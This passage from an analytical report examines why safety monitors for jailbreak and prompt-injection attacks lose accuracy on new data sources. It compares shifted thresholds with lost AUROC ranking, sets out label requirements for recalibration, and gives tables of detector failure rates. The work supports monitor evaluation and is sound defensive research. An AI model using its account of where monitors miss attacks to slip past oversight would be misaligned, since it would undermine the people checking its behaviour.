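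Detection rates are misleading when the threshold is too low. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across 12 families, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested on others, they controlled false alarms better, but some detectors then missed most attacks in certain families.

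### A shifted threshold or a lost ranking

High false-alarm rates on new data can have two causes. The scores may have shifted together, with harmful cases still scoring above harmless ones, in which case the developer can repair the monitor by moving the threshold. Or harmful cases may no longer score above harmless ones, and then no threshold will work well. The developer can tell these causes apart by measuring the AUROC on the new source.

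Biswas's results for 150 attacks placed in emails and tables include examples of both. The detection and false-alarm rates in this table are for the old threshold.

| Detector | AUROC on the calibration dataset | AUROC on the new source | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.96 | 0.91 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 0.94 | 0.63 | 30.7% | 14.5% |
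| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 0.78 | 0.59 | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 30.7% | 39.7% |

The judge detected 68.8% of attacks on the calibration dataset. On the new source, it kept most of its ability to rank attacks above harmless documents, but its threshold was too high. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, which is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence. Lowering the threshold until the judge flagged 1% of harmless documents would catch more attacks, but an AUROC of 0.91 does not determine how many more.

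ProtectAI-v2 has the opposite problem. Its AUROC is below 0.5, and it flagged harmless documents more often than documents containing an attack. Raising its threshold would reduce both false alarms and detections.

Zhang and colleagues tested the remedy. They kept the probes' weights and moved each threshold to the 95th percentile of harmless scores on the new benchmark. False alarms fell to between 4.2% and 5.1%, but average detection rates were only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with 5% for random scores. Choosing the thresholds with the help of the test labels raised the averages only to between 6.9% and 14.8%. The transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, so no threshold could have separated harmful from harmless examples well.

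For comparison, the team reports that probes trained on the new benchmark had detection rates of 34.4% to 88.9%. That range matches their results from splits grouped by request, in which the same photographs could appear in both training and test data. When they kept the photographs separate, the rates were 29.9% to 41.3%. The loss from transfer is therefore smaller than a comparison with the first range suggests, though still large.

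DonkeyRail also has a problem that changing its threshold cannot fix. Its AUROC was 0.998 on its original test data, but for many of those cases the "harmful" label recorded only whether a reply contained one fixed phrase. Xiao instead labelled a reply by what later agents did after receiving it. With these labels, DonkeyRail's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless replies was 0.64 in the later experiment and 0.41 in the earlier one. Testing on the original data could not have revealed this at any threshold, because the same labelling rule applied to the calibration and held-out parts.

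Worrall's distinction fits these cases. A physicist who replaces a sodium lamp with a different kind of lamp has to measure the wavelength again, and nobody counts that against the wave theory. Similarly, a monitor that needs a new threshold for each source can still separate harmful from harmless cases everywhere. Data from one source gave the old threshold only conditional support, which did not extend to the next source. But if the monitor no longer ranks harmful cases above harmless ones on a new source, that counts against the claim that it works beyond its original source, whatever threshold the developer chooses.

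### How many labelled cases a new threshold needs

A developer who knows that only the level of the scores has changed may need very few new labels to reset the threshold. For example, if harmless scores follow a bell curve and the whole curve moves up by two standard deviations on a new source, a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on the old source gives 64% on the new one. She can label ten harmless cases from the new source, compare their average score with the old average, and raise the threshold by the difference. Her estimate of the shift has a standard error of about 0.32 standard deviations. Across repeated samples, the new false-alarm rate averages 5.8% and lies between 2.5% and 9.2% about two times in three.

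Ten cases therefore close most of the gap in this example, but only because the curve kept its shape and width. If she won't assume this, the best she can do with ten cases is to set the threshold at their highest score. Her false-alarm rate will then average 9%, with an upper limit of 26% at 95% confidence.

Once the developer has used the ten cases to set the new threshold, she can't also use them to test it. Zhang and colleagues make clear that they measured the 4.2% to 5.1% on the same harmless cases they had used to set their new thresholds, so those rates were bound to be close to 5%. Under the freeze-and-test-once protocol, the developer would need unused cases from the same source. Tehabsim and colleagues had such cases because they divided the ToxicChat prompts before recalibrating.

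An operator may be able to recalibrate without labelling anything. If attacks are rare, she can set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of all traffic. Even if every flagged request were harmless and one request in 100 were an attack, the false-alarm rate would be only 1/99, or 1.01%. But to check whether the monitor still ranks attacks above harmless requests, she needs examples of attacks from the new source, which are usually much harder to obtain than unlabelled traffic.

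If a developer needs new data to set a threshold for every customer, she can claim that her monitor works after local calibration, but not that the false-alarm rate on her own benchmark will hold for a customer who skips that step.

### Separating the author from the task

None of these studies isolates the effect of a new writer. Biswas moved from short prompts to emails and tables, and Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated instructions to real conversations. In both cases the writers, the type of text and the reasons for writing changed together. The labelling rules may have changed too. A high false-alarm rate on a new dataset could also mean that its labels are wrong, or that the two teams disagree about borderline cases.

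Fomin's data allow a rough comparison in which the type of text changes less. Four of the harmless datasets consist of instructions and questions for a chatbot. Each time Fomin left one out, the Llama probe had the same fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset left out | Prompts | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |

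The rates on the four datasets average 3.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Sampling error is at most 0.7 points for each. If rates vary as much across other sources, the rate on the next one could easily be twice the average or close to zero.

These four figures are only a crude guide to differences between authors, because the datasets cover different subjects and the probe was retrained for each one. Some harmless prompts also appear in more than one dataset, so the probe may have seen a few of the supposedly new prompts in training, which would make the measured false-alarm rates too low.

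AdvBench and HarmBench allow a similar comparison among the harmful datasets, since both contain direct requests for harmful material. When Fomin left out one at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. When both were left out together, the average detection rate for the pair fell from 71% to 45%. Training on one team's harmful requests therefore seems to help with the other's, though the task is not quite the same because HarmBench also includes requests with additional context.

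Research on language understanding has used a cleaner design. Crowd workers write the examples for many benchmarks, and a few workers often write most of them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) split such benchmarks by author and found that models often did worse on examples from people whose work was absent from the training data. All the workers on a benchmark had the same task and instructions, so the main difference was who wrote the examples.

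A second team can also rebuild a benchmark from the original instructions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet, but the ranking of models stayed the same. Even this careful repetition produced somewhat different images, so holding everything else constant is evidently hard. The study measured accuracy, so it does not show how much a monitor's false-alarm rate would change at a fixed threshold.

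Two teams could independently build benchmarks for a safety monitor, given the same written policy, list of harms and number of templates to write. Each team would divide its benchmark by template into a calibration slice and a held-out part. A researcher would set one threshold on each slice and test both thresholds on both held-out parts. If team A's threshold gave 1% false alarms on its own held-out part and 4% on team B's, while team B's gave 1% on its own and 0.2% on team A's, the teams' harmless cases would be scoring at different levels. If the AUROC were equally high on both parts, the monitor would need only a different threshold for each.

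Asking many people to write a few templates each would be a better way to measure how much authors usually differ. The developer in the running example wrote all 20 harmless templates herself. If 20 people had each written one, the variance between authors in her estimate would have been divided by 20, as the variance between templates already was. This would require few extra transcripts, but it would work only if the authors did not all use the same language model to fill in their templates.
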